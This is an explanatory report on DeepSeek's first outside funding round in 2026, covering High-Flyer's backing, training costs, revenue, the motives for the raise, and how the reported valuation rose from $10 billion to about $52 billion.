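# DeepSeek's first outside funding round: the talks of April and May 2026

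## DeepSeek and its finances before April 2026

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China, that develops large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and publishes them for anyone to download. News broke in April 2026 that it was negotiating with outside investors for the first time. The technology publication The Information reported a plan to raise at least $300 million at a valuation of more than $10 billion, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek reportedly launches first funding round at over $10 billion valuation* (2026). The round closed in June and was much larger. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) put the sum at about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and the company's value at more than 350 billion yuan, based on a filing by a luggage maker with a small indirect stake.

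Until then DeepSeek had relied on its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and on High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang co-founded and still controls.

### High-Flyer and its chips

Liang, the son of an elementary school teacher, was born in 1985 in Zhanjiang, a poor city in the southern province of Guangdong. He studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and began trading Chinese shares with two classmates in 2008. In 2015 the three set up High-Flyer as a quantitative hedge fund, which picks investments using computer models rather than a manager's judgement. Its early models used prices and trading volumes, and the firm added machine learning in 2016. By 2021 it managed more than 90 billion yuan, according to TechCentral's *Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund rout* (2025), a profile by Bloomberg reporters.

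In December 2021, after record losses at some of its funds, High-Flyer told clients "We feel deeply guilty" and stopped accepting new money. Its assets had fallen to around 60 billion yuan by the start of 2025, so it was shrinking while it paid for DeepSeek's start.

High-Flyer began buying graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, before it had any plan to build a language model. Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, the first public interview with Liang, reported that the fund had about 100 cards in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and 10,000 in 2021. It spent some 200 million yuan on a first cluster, Firefly I, and a billion yuan (about $150 million) on a second, Firefly II, with roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Liang conceded that trading alone would have needed only a few cards. He attributed the rest to curiosity and compared the purchase to a family buying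 a piano because it can afford one and has people who want to play. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*, likewise describes the buying from 2021 on as a side project. The timing was fortunate, because the United States later barred the sale of such chips to China.

In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches human ability across most tasks. DeepSeek started a month later as a separate research group led by Liang (Fortune, 2025). Some of its first staff were on loan from High-Flyer. Liang told Yu that High-Flyer was "one of our funders" and had an adequate research budget. He said the fund also gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity and could redirect that money to research if necessary.

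High-Flyer backed DeepSeek with cash from its research budget and the use of machines it had already bought. Neither company has published accounts showing how much of each DeepSeek received. Outsiders disagree even about the number of chips. According to TechCentral, the analyst Dylan Patel speculated in early 2025 that DeepSeek needed at least 50,000 of Nvidia's more powerful H100s, which would imply far more spending than the known clusters account for.

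### Why Liang turned investors away

In May 2023 Liang told Yu that he was talking to possible funders, although later news reports describe DeepSeek as having refused outside money from the beginning. He said many venture capital firms had doubts about paying for research. A venture fund has to return money to its own backers within a set number of years, so it wants products that bring it closer to an "exit", a stock-market listing or a sale of its stake. Liang intended to put research first and thought venture money would be hard to get on those terms. He also saw no commercial case for basic research, which he thought earned a very low return.

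By July 2024 Liang's position had hardened. DeepSeek had just started a price war in China with its V2 model, and Yu asked whether it planned to raise funds. Liang said it had no such plan in the short term, because "the problem we are facing is never money" but the American embargo on advanced chips. He added that more investment did not necessarily produce more innovation, or the big companies would already have done all the innovating. According to Yu, DeepSeek was the only one of China's seven large-model startups that had not raised capital.

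Liang limited his answer to the short term and based it on DeepSeek's circumstances. He said that cash was plentiful and chips were the bottleneck, so his answer could change if that did. CnTechPost reports that DeepSeek rejected venture capitalists and large technology companies several times before the talks of 2026.

### What a funding round does

To accept such an offer, Liang would have had to let others own part of DeepSeek. In most rounds of this kind, the company sells new shares, so the money goes to the company and not to its existing owners.

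In an invented example, a company's founder holds all 900 of its shares. Investors agree that the company is worth $90 million, or $100,000 a share, before they invest. This is the pre-money valuation. They put in $10 million and receive 100 new shares. The post-money valuation is $100 million, the original $90 million plus the new cash. The investors now own 100 of the 1,000 shares, or 10%. The founder still holds 900 shares, but they now make up 90% of the company, down from 100%, a fall called dilution.

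In general, investors who put an amount *I* into a company with a pre-money valuation *P* receive the fraction

*I* / (*P* + *I*).

The stake implied by a news report depends on whether the valuation it gives is pre-money or post-money. If the $90 million had been the post-money figure, the same $10 million would have bought 11.1%.

Rounds often have several investors. Because negotiating with each one separately would be slow, one of them, the lead investor, usually negotiates the price and terms with the company, and the others accept them. In the example, the lead might supply $6 million of the $10 million, and two smaller firms might supply the rest.

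Under the first figures reported by The Information, DeepSeek would have sold 2.9% of the company for $300 million if the $10 billion valuation was pre-money, or 3% if it was post-money. The June terms, 50 billion yuan at a post-money valuation of about 350 billion, come to roughly 14%. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), a Reuters report with its headline figure in Singapore dollars, one fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265%, which implies a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan. The filing does not specify whether the shares were new or existing, according to the report, so the value implied by this transaction may differ from the official price of the round.

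### V3, R1 and the $6 million figure

DeepSeek became famous outside the industry through two models. The first, V3, came out in December 2024. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process any given token (a word or fragment of a word). V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion for each token, which saves a great deal of computation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) reports performance comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models.

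R1, released on 20 January 2025, added reasoning. DeepSeek started from the V3 base model and had it attempt problems with checkable answers, 16 times each. A program scored the attempts, and training then made the better ones in each group more likely. In a first version, R1-Zero, the score depended almost entirely on whether the final answer was right. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. R1 itself went through further stages that made its writing more readable. The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) places R1 level with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time.

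A week after the release, shares in Nvidia and similar companies lost close to $1 trillion in value in one day. Investors had begun to ask whether AI needed such enormous spending, with a training cost of about $6 million in mind. That figure comes from DeepSeek's two papers. In both, the company multiplied hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

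| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparation of training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

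The two totals add up to $5.87 million and cover only the successful training runs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Neither total includes salaries. The R1 figures also exclude trials on a smaller model, run on A100 chips before the main training. V3's final tuning used a reasoning model from the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours reported for that tuning are very unlikely to include training that model.

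Rental cost is also a poor measure of what DeepSeek's backers had to spend. A company that owns its cluster pays for the chips up front and keeps paying to run them, even on experiments that fail. Firefly II alone, an older cluster with different chips, cost more than 25 times as much as the V3 training run.

The figure is still plausible, and impressively low, as the price of one training run. *LLMs4All* compares it with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, though GPT-4 was an older model and OpenAI never published a comparable breakdown. It is a mistake to treat the figure as the cost of developing the model or running the company, yet even Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) describes it as the reported budget that DeepSeek needed to develop its model.

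### Income and losses

DeepSeek's fame brought in little money. The company offered its chatbot free and without ads, and made its money by charging developers for access to its models through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests and receive answers. This was still the case in September 2026, when almost all revenue came from API fees and none from the chatbot, according to Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

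DeepSeek deliberately kept those fees low. Liang told Yu in 2024 that the company set its prices slightly above cost. The accompanying article called DeepSeek "already profitable", which can only sensibly refer to the margin on each request. The company as a whole cannot have been profitable a year later.

The only revenue figures for the period before the talks were published afterwards and came from anonymous sources. In August 2026 The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cited two people with knowledge of the company's finances. It reported revenue of about 475 million yuan for January to July 2026, roughly ten times the total for all of 2025. That puts 2025 revenue at somewhat under 50 million yuan, or about $7 million. A valuation of $10 billion would have been more than a thousand times as much, so investors in April were not paying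 for existing sales. By September annualised revenue, the latest rate of sales projected over a full year, had reached $1 billion, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*, but by then the first round had closed and DeepSeek had raised its prices.

DeepSeek had a net loss of 935 million yuan (roughly $135 million) in 2025, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* (2026). It spent about 1.2 billion yuan that year on AI infrastructure, which covers renting servers and buying chips, according to Zhang's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元* (2026). This spending can exceed the loss because accountants spread the cost of purchased equipment over several years.

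High-Flyer could apparently carry a loss of this size. Its funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025, and it managed more than 70 billion yuan by January 2026. Li Minghong, an investment director in Shanghai quoted by Bloomberg, estimated that the firm could have earned more than $700 million in revenue that year, assuming it charges 1% of assets and 20% of gains. A rough check supports this. If assets grew 56.6% to 70 billion yuan, the gain was about 25 billion, and 20% of that is 5 billion yuan, or about $700 million. The estimate assumes every client pays the full rate, and High-Flyer has to pay its own staff and other shareholders before any money reaches DeepSeek. Still, the estimated revenue is about five times DeepSeek's 2025 loss.

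## Why DeepSeek sought outside money

DeepSeek was probably not running out of cash when it opened talks in April 2026, since High-Flyer could cover its losses. Two people with knowledge of the talks said it had no urgent or significant need for outside capital, according to the Financial Times' *DeepSeek targets $20bn valuation to stop poaching of staff*, published around 23 April. Yet by June the company had raised $7.4 billion, nearly 25 times the $300 million first reported.

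Press reports gave four motives: to put a market price on employees' share options, to stop researchers from leaving, to pay for computing, and to catch up with a new model from the American company Anthropic. Nearly all of these reports rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have had a stake in what was reported, so the best way to test each motive is to compare it with the dates and the sums.

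### A price for share options

A share option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, called the strike price. Employees usually earn this right in stages over several years, which gives them a reason to stay. Suppose a researcher has an option on one share with a strike price of $10. If the share is worth $50 when she uses the option, she pays $10 and gains $40. If it is worth $8, she leaves the option unused and loses nothing. An option with strike price *K*, on a share worth *S*, therefore pays

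max(*S* − *K*, 0).

The contract states *K*, but someone has to determine *S*. A listed company can use its stock market price, and a private one usually uses the price from its latest funding round. DeepSeek had never had a round, so its staff depended on the company's own valuation. An industry insider quoted in Liu Xiaojie's *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (2026) argued that top researchers would not fully trust this paper wealth until outside institutions had invested at that price.

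This was a serious weakness because options typically make up a large part of an AI researcher's pay, and sometimes most of it. One of the Financial Times' sources considered DeepSeek's cash pay competitive, but rival companies could also put a value on the options they offered. Investors had valued Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, at $18 billion. MiniMax and Zhipu, two developers listed in Hong Kong, had market values of $34 billion and $58 billion. Options on 0.1% of DeepSeek with a negligible strike price would be worth about $10 million if the company was worth $10 billion, and $50 million if it was worth $50 billion. Before the talks, no outside investor had invested in DeepSeek at either valuation.

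Selling a small stake can be enough to value all of a company's shares, including those under option, because the company can apply the price of the new shares to the rest. The first reported terms meant selling only about 3% of DeepSeek. The investment has to be large enough that the buyers examine the business and bargain seriously, but raising more than that adds little to the credibility of the price. The valuation is still approximate, since investors often receive shares with additional rights, such as being paid first if the company is sold, so an employee's ordinary share may be worth less than theirs.

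The Financial Times' sources expected DeepSeek to raise a "nominal figure" in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. One of them said that if Liang could not agree terms with investors, he was considering having DeepSeek buy back some of its own shares or calculate a valuation from its performance. A buyback takes cash out of a company, so Liang is unlikely to have considered one if his main aim was to raise money. Only one person described these alternatives, but they are the best evidence that in April he cared more about the valuation than the money.

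The insider cited by Liu Xiaojie thought DeepSeek wanted to help staff cash out as well as to value their options. A funding round puts a price on the shares, but the money from new shares goes to the company, so staff would still need a buyback, a private buyer or a stock-market listing to cash out. By July, DeepSeek was planning a possible listing in Shanghai in 2027, three people told The Information.

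### The researchers who left

By then, DeepSeek urgently needed a valuation because rivals were hiring its researchers. The press has repeatedly reported five prominent departures. The details below come from Liu Xiaojie, the Financial Times and labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4*.

| Researcher | Known for | Date | New employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | Architecture of the V2 model | Joined in November 2025 | Xiaomi |
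| Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek's first language model | Left in late 2025 | Tencent |
| Ruan Chong | Models that handle images as well as text | Joined in January 2026 | DeepRoute.ai, a driving-software company |
| Wei Haoran | DeepSeek-OCR, which reads text in images | Left around Chinese New Year 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Guo Daya | The R1 reasoning model | Move reported on 16 April 2026 | ByteDance |

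Not every case is clearly one of poaching. According to labindex, Ruan left DeepSeek in early 2025, long before starting at DeepRoute.ai.

DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 model, published in late April, marks only 10 of nearly 300 contributors as having left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). The Financial Times' sources said that most of the staff were committed to Liang's approach and valued the freedom of a research lab. But the people who left had been central to several of DeepSeek's best-known models. The company hires few experienced researchers from elsewhere and relies mainly on new graduates and former interns, so even a few senior departures hurt it.

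DeepSeek was competing with offers like the one Guo took at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. His pay there could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Bingyan Wang, 2026) relayed the figure from the Chinese outlet LatePost. Ten such packages paid in cash would cost a billion yuan a year, more than DeepSeek's net loss in 2025. With stock options, DeepSeek could make large offers while spending little cash, provided researchers believed the options were valuable.

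The news about Guo came out one day before the first report of the funding talks. The talks were already under way by then, so the news cannot have prompted them, although Liang probably knew of Guo's move earlier. The other four had already left, which may be why Liu Xiaojie's insider called the change of policy "too late".

Liang was still worried about his staff after the round had grown much larger. According to *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu Jing, 2026), which summarizes his remarks, he told investors at an online meeting in mid-May that keeping the team stable mattered more than money and resources. His most important demand was that they not poach DeepSeek's people.

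### The cost of computing

The Information gave a different motive in its first report of the talks, on 17 April. Five people said DeepSeek wanted a bigger "war chest" for the expensive contest to develop leading models. The same report mentioned computing and higher pay as possible uses of the money, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026). One of the Financial Times' sources also said the most sensible partners would be companies with plenty of cloud and computing capacity, because DeepSeek needed it.

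The fullest case for this motive is in Crossing the River's *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*, a translated summary of an article on the Chinese technology site 36Kr. According to the summary, DeepSeek's training clusters were growing from thousands of chips to tens of thousands, some made by Nvidia and some by Huawei. It argues that High-Flyer, though rich, could not keep paying for a race against the world's largest technology companies. An AI entrepreneur likewise told Liu Xiaojie that Liang could not subsidise DeepSeek from the hedge fund indefinitely.

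The 36Kr article also puts Liang's personal income from High-Flyer in 2025 at more than $700 million. This looks like a misreading of Li Minghong's estimate, which was of the firm's revenue.

Even so, $300 million was less than half of that estimated revenue. It would have covered less than two years of AI infrastructure spending at the 2025 rate of 1.2 billion yuan a year. The money would have been useful, but High-Flyer could probably have found it without giving outsiders a share of DeepSeek.

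The 50 billion yuan from the June round would pay for more than 40 years of infrastructure at the 2025 rate of spending, and it is about ten times High-Flyer's estimated revenue for that year. Liang had little reason to raise so much unless he expected DeepSeek's spending to rise many times over. People familiar with the deal said the company would use the money for research and development and to expand its computing infrastructure, according to *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. How much infrastructure it could buy would depend on the supply of chips, which Liang had named in 2024 as the real constraint.

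Some observers linked the fundraising to delays in launching V4, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 23)* (2026). DeepSeek released the model the next day and the round kept growing, so the delay cannot explain the later increase.

### Anthropic's Mythos preview

On 26 June, after the round had closed, The Information reported that the preview of Mythos had changed Liang's mind about outside money, citing three people familiar with his thinking. Anthropic described Mythos as powerful enough to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Liang concluded that matching such models would require far more money for data and computing, according to a summary of the report in The Next Web's *DeepSeek's $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China's AI cash surge* (2026).

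Anthropic (2026) announced the preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, an effort with Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies to secure critical software. The first report of DeepSeek's talks came ten days later. The preview could therefore have prompted the talks, but the interval is short. In those ten days, Liang would have had to give up a policy of several years, choose a price and approach investors, and five people would have had to tell journalists about it. A founder with Liang's control over his company could move that fast, and Liu Jing also dates the formal start of the fundraising to April.

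Mythos explains the growth of the round better than its beginning. If it had already convinced Liang that he needed vastly more money, $300 million was an odd amount to seek. The reported target was "at least" that much, but some 16 days after the preview, the Financial Times' sources still expected a few hundred million dollars. Either they did not know Liang's plans, or he had not yet decided on a large raise.

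Both sets of sources may also have had reasons to tell the story as they did. A company negotiating with investors benefits if they believe it doesn't need their money. After the investors had paid a high price, a race to match a formidable American model made that price easier to justify. There is no evidence that anyone slanted their account for these reasons, but neither set of sources was disinterested.

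Liang's reported remarks only partly support the Mythos account. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* is a translation of selected answers from an unconfirmed recording of the May meeting. In it, Liang says DeepSeek cannot afford to pay people to produce or mark up as many high-quality training examples as its American rivals do. Asked later whether the new money would change this, he answers that existing capital was enough to expand the work at full speed and that the real limit was time. If the recording is genuine, he did not believe money alone would let DeepSeek catch up on data, which leaves the need for computing power as the stronger reason for a large raise.

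### From a small raise to a large one

The round grew both because DeepSeek's valuation rose and because the company sold a larger stake. At the June valuation of about $52 billion, the original 3% stake would have brought in about $1.6 billion, roughly five times the first target. To raise $7.4 billion, DeepSeek had to sell about 14% of itself, nearly five times the original stake.

DeepSeek could have raised its price without a new motive. It increased its target valuation to more than $20 billion after its first discussions attracted immense interest, according to a source cited in The Information's *Tencent, Alibaba in Talks to Invest in DeepSeek at $20 Billion-Plus Valuation*, published on 22 April. A company that wanted only to price its options would welcome this, because the options its staff already held would be worth more. But it would not need to sell more shares, because selling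 14% instead of 3% brings much more dilution and does little to make the price more believable.

Liang put about $3 billion into the round himself, so outsiders supplied around $4.4 billion, still almost 15 times the first target. The need to value the options cannot explain his investment, because a founder who buys shares in his own company provides no independent evidence of their value. He may have wanted to protect his control as the round grew, to give DeepSeek more to spend, or both.

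DeepSeek seems to have changed its plan in late April or early May. Liu Jing reports that it at first asked each investor for at least 5 billion yuan, about $740 million, and later reduced the minimum to 1.5 billion. The original minimum was more than twice the entire raise reported on 17 April, so DeepSeek cannot have set it while planning to raise a few hundred million dollars in total. If the Financial Times' sources were up to date, the larger plan took shape after about 23 April, and by the mid-May meeting DeepSeek had mostly chosen its investors.

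Liang most likely wanted a credible price for employees' stock options at first, because researchers were leaving, and then used strong investor demand to pay for a much larger computing programme. He may well have decided he needed one because of Mythos. He could instead have wanted billions from the start and named a low figure to test the market. That would fit the "war chest" that The Information's sources described in April, but it fits less well with his interest in a buyback.

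In mid-July, soon after DeepSeek got its market price in June, The Information reported that the company was seeking another 50 billion yuan in a second round. Later that month DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending the deal, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. It then raised $15.9 billion in October at a valuation of $90 billion, according to a Crunchbase report cited by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. In September, The Information had put the second round at $7.5 billion. Even $7.5 billion is far more than a company would need to raise just to update the price of its options.

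## How the reported valuation rose from $10 billion to about $50 billion

The press put DeepSeek's value at $10 billion on 17 April 2026 and at $45 billion to $50 billion on 6 May. The figure then changed little before the round closed in June. DeepSeek announced none of these numbers. Every valuation came from unnamed sources until July, when two companies with small indirect stakes disclosed what they had paid.

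### The reports from April to July

The Information's article of 17 April cited five people for the talks as a whole. Bloomberg Law and Reuters, which relayed the story the same day, attributed the $300 million and $10 billion figures to two people, and Reuters could not verify either figure. Three days later, sources at Chinese state-owned investment institutions called the story highly credible and said that places in the round were extremely scarce, according to Leci Zhang (2026), in *Chinese AI star DeepSeek eyes $10 billion valuation*.

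There was less evidence for the next increase, to more than $20 billion. On 22 April four people told The Information that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest, but only one of them gave the new valuation.

Two larger figures appeared on 6 May. The Financial Times reported that a state fund was in talks to lead the round at a valuation of about $45 billion, with the terms still open, according to CnTechPost's *China's chip fund in talks to lead DeepSeek funding*. Reuters' *DeepSeek Targets $50 Billion Valuation in First Funding Round* (2026) cited three sources for a valuation of up to $50 billion, and separate sources for a raise of $3 billion to $4 billion. A person close to the negotiations told the Shanghai Securities News that the talks were real but the parties had not yet set a valuation, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Fundo estatal chinês negocia liderar primeira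 rodada de investimento na DeepSeek* (2026).

After that, the main news was the size of the round. The Information reported a target of up to 50 billion yuan on 8 May, and Bloomberg reported 70 billion yuan on 22 May. By early June the figure was back at 50 billion yuan, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Slated to Raise $7 Billion in Maiden Funding Round* (2026).

| Date | Outlet | Sources | Valuation | Size of round |
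|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | The Information | Two for the figures, five for the talks | At least $10 billion | At least $300 million |
| 22 April | The Information | One for the price, four for the talks | More than $20 billion | — |
| 6 May | Financial Times | People familiar with the matter | About $45 billion | — |
| 6 May | Reuters | Three for the valuation, others for the size | Up to $50 billion | $3–4 billion |
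| 8 May | The Information | Two | — | Up to 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion) |
| 22 May | Bloomberg | — | — | 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion) |
| 3 June | Reuters | People with knowledge of the matter | 350–400 billion yuan ($52–59 billion), post-money | About 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) |
| 15 June | The Information | Two | More than $50 billion | More than 50 billion yuan |
| 16 July | Reuters | A company filing | 350.88 billion yuan ($51.8 billion), implied | — |

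### Who invested, and at what price

The Information reported on 15 June that the round had closed. TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) noted the next day that neither DeepSeek nor the investors had confirmed it. The amounts below come from Jennifer Read's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*, which draws on The Information. The percentages were calculated by dividing each amount by the 350.88 billion yuan implied by the July filing.

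| Investor | Business | Billion yuan | Share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Founder | 20 | 5.7%, on top of his existing stake |
| Tencent | Internet services | 10 | 2.8% |
| CATL | Batteries | 5 | 1.4% |
| JD.com | Online retail | 3 | 0.9% |
| NetEase | Games | 3 | 0.9% |
| IDG Capital | Investment firm | 3 | 0.9% |
| National AI fund | State investment | 1 | 0.3% |

CATL, or Contemporary Amperex Technology, is best known for electric car batteries. It had begun to look for business in AI data centres, which need power equipment and energy storage. On 22 May, The Information reported that CATL planned to invest in DeepSeek. Alibaba, which several reports had named as a likely investor, is not on the list.

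These sums come to 45 billion yuan, so other investors must have supplied at least 5 billion. Reuters had named Monolith Management as a possible participant. Sacra counts 12 institutional investors, whereas Reuters had expected fewer than 10 investors. The difference may depend on how one counts funds that pool money from several companies.

The best evidence of the price comes from one such fund, to which a subsidiary of the luggage maker Anhui Korrun contributed 40 million of the 2.9 billion yuan. Korrun's filing implies a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan for DeepSeek. A second disclosure implies a similar valuation. Jiuan Medical said its Hong Kong subsidiary had invested 750 million yuan through another fund for about 0.21% of DeepSeek, Reuters reported. That would value DeepSeek at about 357 billion yuan. Because the 0.21% is rounded, the true figure could be between about 349 billion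 and 366 billion, a range that includes Korrun's.

Liang supplied two-fifths of the money, but the price outside investors paid also supports the valuation. They bought roughly 8.5% of the company for about 30 billion yuan, and both disclosures concern their investments.

### Adding the new money

The two valuations reported on 6 May could describe the same deal. If the Financial Times' $45 billion was a pre-money figure, adding the $3 billion to $4 billion raise reported by Reuters would give a post-money valuation of $48 billion to $49 billion, close to the $50 billion that Reuters gave as the upper end. This is a calculation, and neither report specified whether its valuation was pre-money or post-money.

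The June terms make the reading more plausible. Subtracting the 50 billion yuan of new money from the post-money valuation of 351 billion leaves about 301 billion yuan, or $44 billion. DeepSeek and its investors may have settled on 300 billion yuan, which converts to $44 billion at the exchange rate Reuters used on 6 May. Crossing the River also reported in May that Tencent was considering investing 6 billion yuan for approximately 2% of the company. A stake of exactly 2% would imply a valuation of 300 billion yuan, but the percentage is rough enough that the valuation could equally be 350 billion.

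If this is right, the price of a DeepSeek share hardly changed between 6 May and the close, and the apparent rise from $45 billion to $52 billion was the cash going into the company. The overall increase is also a little smaller than it looks. From April to June the pre-money valuation rose by a factor of about 4.4, from $10 billion to $44 billion, assuming the first figure was also pre-money. The remaining $7.4 billion of the final valuation was the investors' own money.

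The next table shows what share of DeepSeek investors would have bought under each set of terms. It treats the valuations from April and May as pre-money. The 22 April valuation came without a new round size, so that row keeps the original $300 million. The rows for 8 and 22 May keep the $45 billion valuation because no new valuation came with those terms.

| Date | Pre-money | New money | Post-money | Share sold |
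|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | $10 billion | $0.3 billion | $10.3 billion | 2.9% |
| 22 April | $20 billion | $0.3 billion | $20.3 billion | 1.5% |
| 6 May | $45 billion | $3–4 billion | $48–49 billion | 6.3–8.2% |
| 8 May | $45 billion | $7.35 billion | $52.4 billion | 14.0% |
| 22 May | $45 billion | $10 billion | $55 billion | 18.2% |
| 3 June | $44–52 billion | $7.4 billion | $52–59 billion | 12.5–14.3% |
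| June close | $44.4 billion | $7.4 billion | $51.8 billion | 14.2% |

The reported size of the round roughly doubled between 6 and 8 May. DeepSeek may have raised its target in those two days, or Reuters' sources may have left out Liang's own contribution. Subtracting his 20 billion yuan from the 50-billion-yuan round leaves 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion), a little above the range those sources gave.

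### What comparable companies were worth

DeepSeek had losses and very little revenue, so investors could not value it from the cash they expected it to earn, as they can with a steadily profitable company. They had to look at what others were paying for similar businesses. The obvious comparisons were Zhipu and MiniMax, whose shares had traded in Hong Kong since January, and Moonshot, which was still private.

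The valuations of Zhipu and Moonshot had risen sharply. Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116.20 each when it listed on 8 January, according to *AI大模型概念股｜智譜新模型上線反應佳股價曾飆四成* (2026), a report on the Hong Kong financial site etnet. That price valued the company at about $7 billion, and by late April it was worth $58 billion. Moonshot raised $700 million at a $10 billion valuation in January and by the spring was seeking a valuation of $18 billion, according to *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). Crossing the River reported in May that Moonshot had closed a round at a $20 billion valuation.

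Published values for the two listed companies conflict, largely because their share prices moved sharply from day to day. 星島頭條's *謝峰稱中國已成全球AI專利最大擁有國* (2026) reported that on 13 May Zhipu's shares rose almost 37%, to HK$1,150, and MiniMax's more than 18%, to HK$818. A valuation of Zhipu from the day before would have been about $18 billion lower, a difference roughly equal to Moonshot's entire valuation.

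The table below therefore matches values to dates. The late-April figures are the ones the Financial Times used. Values for later dates are the share price multiplied by about 446 million shares for Zhipu and 314 million for MiniMax, converted at HK$7.80 to the dollar. The share counts are calculated from the prices and market values in 鉅亨網's *港股AI雙雄命運分化* and 可 and 陈's *跻身“万亿俱乐部”* (2026). Other prices come from 星島頭條's *恒指今季检 智谱MiniMax有望晋身科指* (2026) and 金融界's *纳入恒生科指之前最后一个交易日，港股大模型双雄智谱、MiniMax遭遇重挫* (2026).

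| Date | Zhipu | MiniMax | Latest reported value of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | $58 billion | $34 billion | $20 billion |
| 12 May | $48 billion | $28 billion | $45–50 billion |
| 13 May | $66 billion | $33 billion | $45–50 billion |
| 22 May, late morning | $70 billion | $30 billion | $45–50 billion |
| 5 June, day's low | $73 billion | $22 billion | $52–59 billion |
| 22 June | $137 billion | $25 billion | More than $50 billion |
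| 9 July | $116 billion | $12 billion | More than $50 billion |

In mid-May, a valuation of $45 billion to $50 billion put DeepSeek level with Zhipu and well above the other two. Investors who thought DeepSeek's models were at least as good as Zhipu's could regard that as fair, but they could not have justified it by sales. Zhipu's market value on 12 May was about 450 times its 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan. At the same multiple, DeepSeek's revenue of a little under 50 million yuan would make it worth roughly $3 billion.

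DeepSeek's sales did grow quickly afterwards. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue reached $450 million in July, which made the June valuation about 115 times sales. That was still very expensive. The broker Jefferies, quoted by etnet, warned in June that Zhipu was significantly overvalued at 94 times the annualised revenue it hoped to reach by the end of the year. Jefferies put Anthropic's multiple at about 18.

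The stock market was also a weak guide to what Zhipu and MiniMax were worth. Only 4% of Zhipu's shares and 5% of MiniMax's could trade freely in May, according to an HSBC estimate in 星島頭條's *MiniMax及智谱自由流通股比例仅半成* (2026). The rest belonged to founders, staff and early investors who could not yet sell. A few eager buyers could push up the share price, and each company's market value was that price multiplied by all its shares, including those that could not be traded.

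Sceptics could do little to push the price back down, because betting against the shares was expensive. A trader who expects a price to fall can borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. Borrowing MiniMax shares cost about 39% of their price a year, and borrowing Zhipu shares cost 27%, compared with 0.25% for an ordinary, widely traded stock.

The restrictions on selling shares began to expire in July. Holders of almost half of MiniMax's shares became free to sell on 9 July, and the price fell 18% that day to HK$297.40, 64% below its level on 13 May. Only 5.76% of Zhipu's shares became free to sell, and its price rose. An investor who valued DeepSeek in May by comparison with MiniMax would have relied on a price that lasted less than two months, while a comparison with Zhipu would have made DeepSeek look cheap.

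Moonshot may have been the better comparison, because its investors, like DeepSeek's, negotiated a price with the company and could not easily sell their shares the next day. $45 billion looks high next to Moonshot's valuation, which was less than half that.

### Why the price rose

The opening figure of $10 billion was probably too low, since it doubled in five days, during which DeepSeek released no new model and published no results. In April DeepSeek, the most famous Chinese AI company, asked for the valuation that Moonshot had obtained in January, before prices rose sharply across the industry. The sources said "at least" $10 billion, so the figure may have been a floor from the start. Liang also had no pressing reason to ask for more if he mainly wanted a price for his employees' options.

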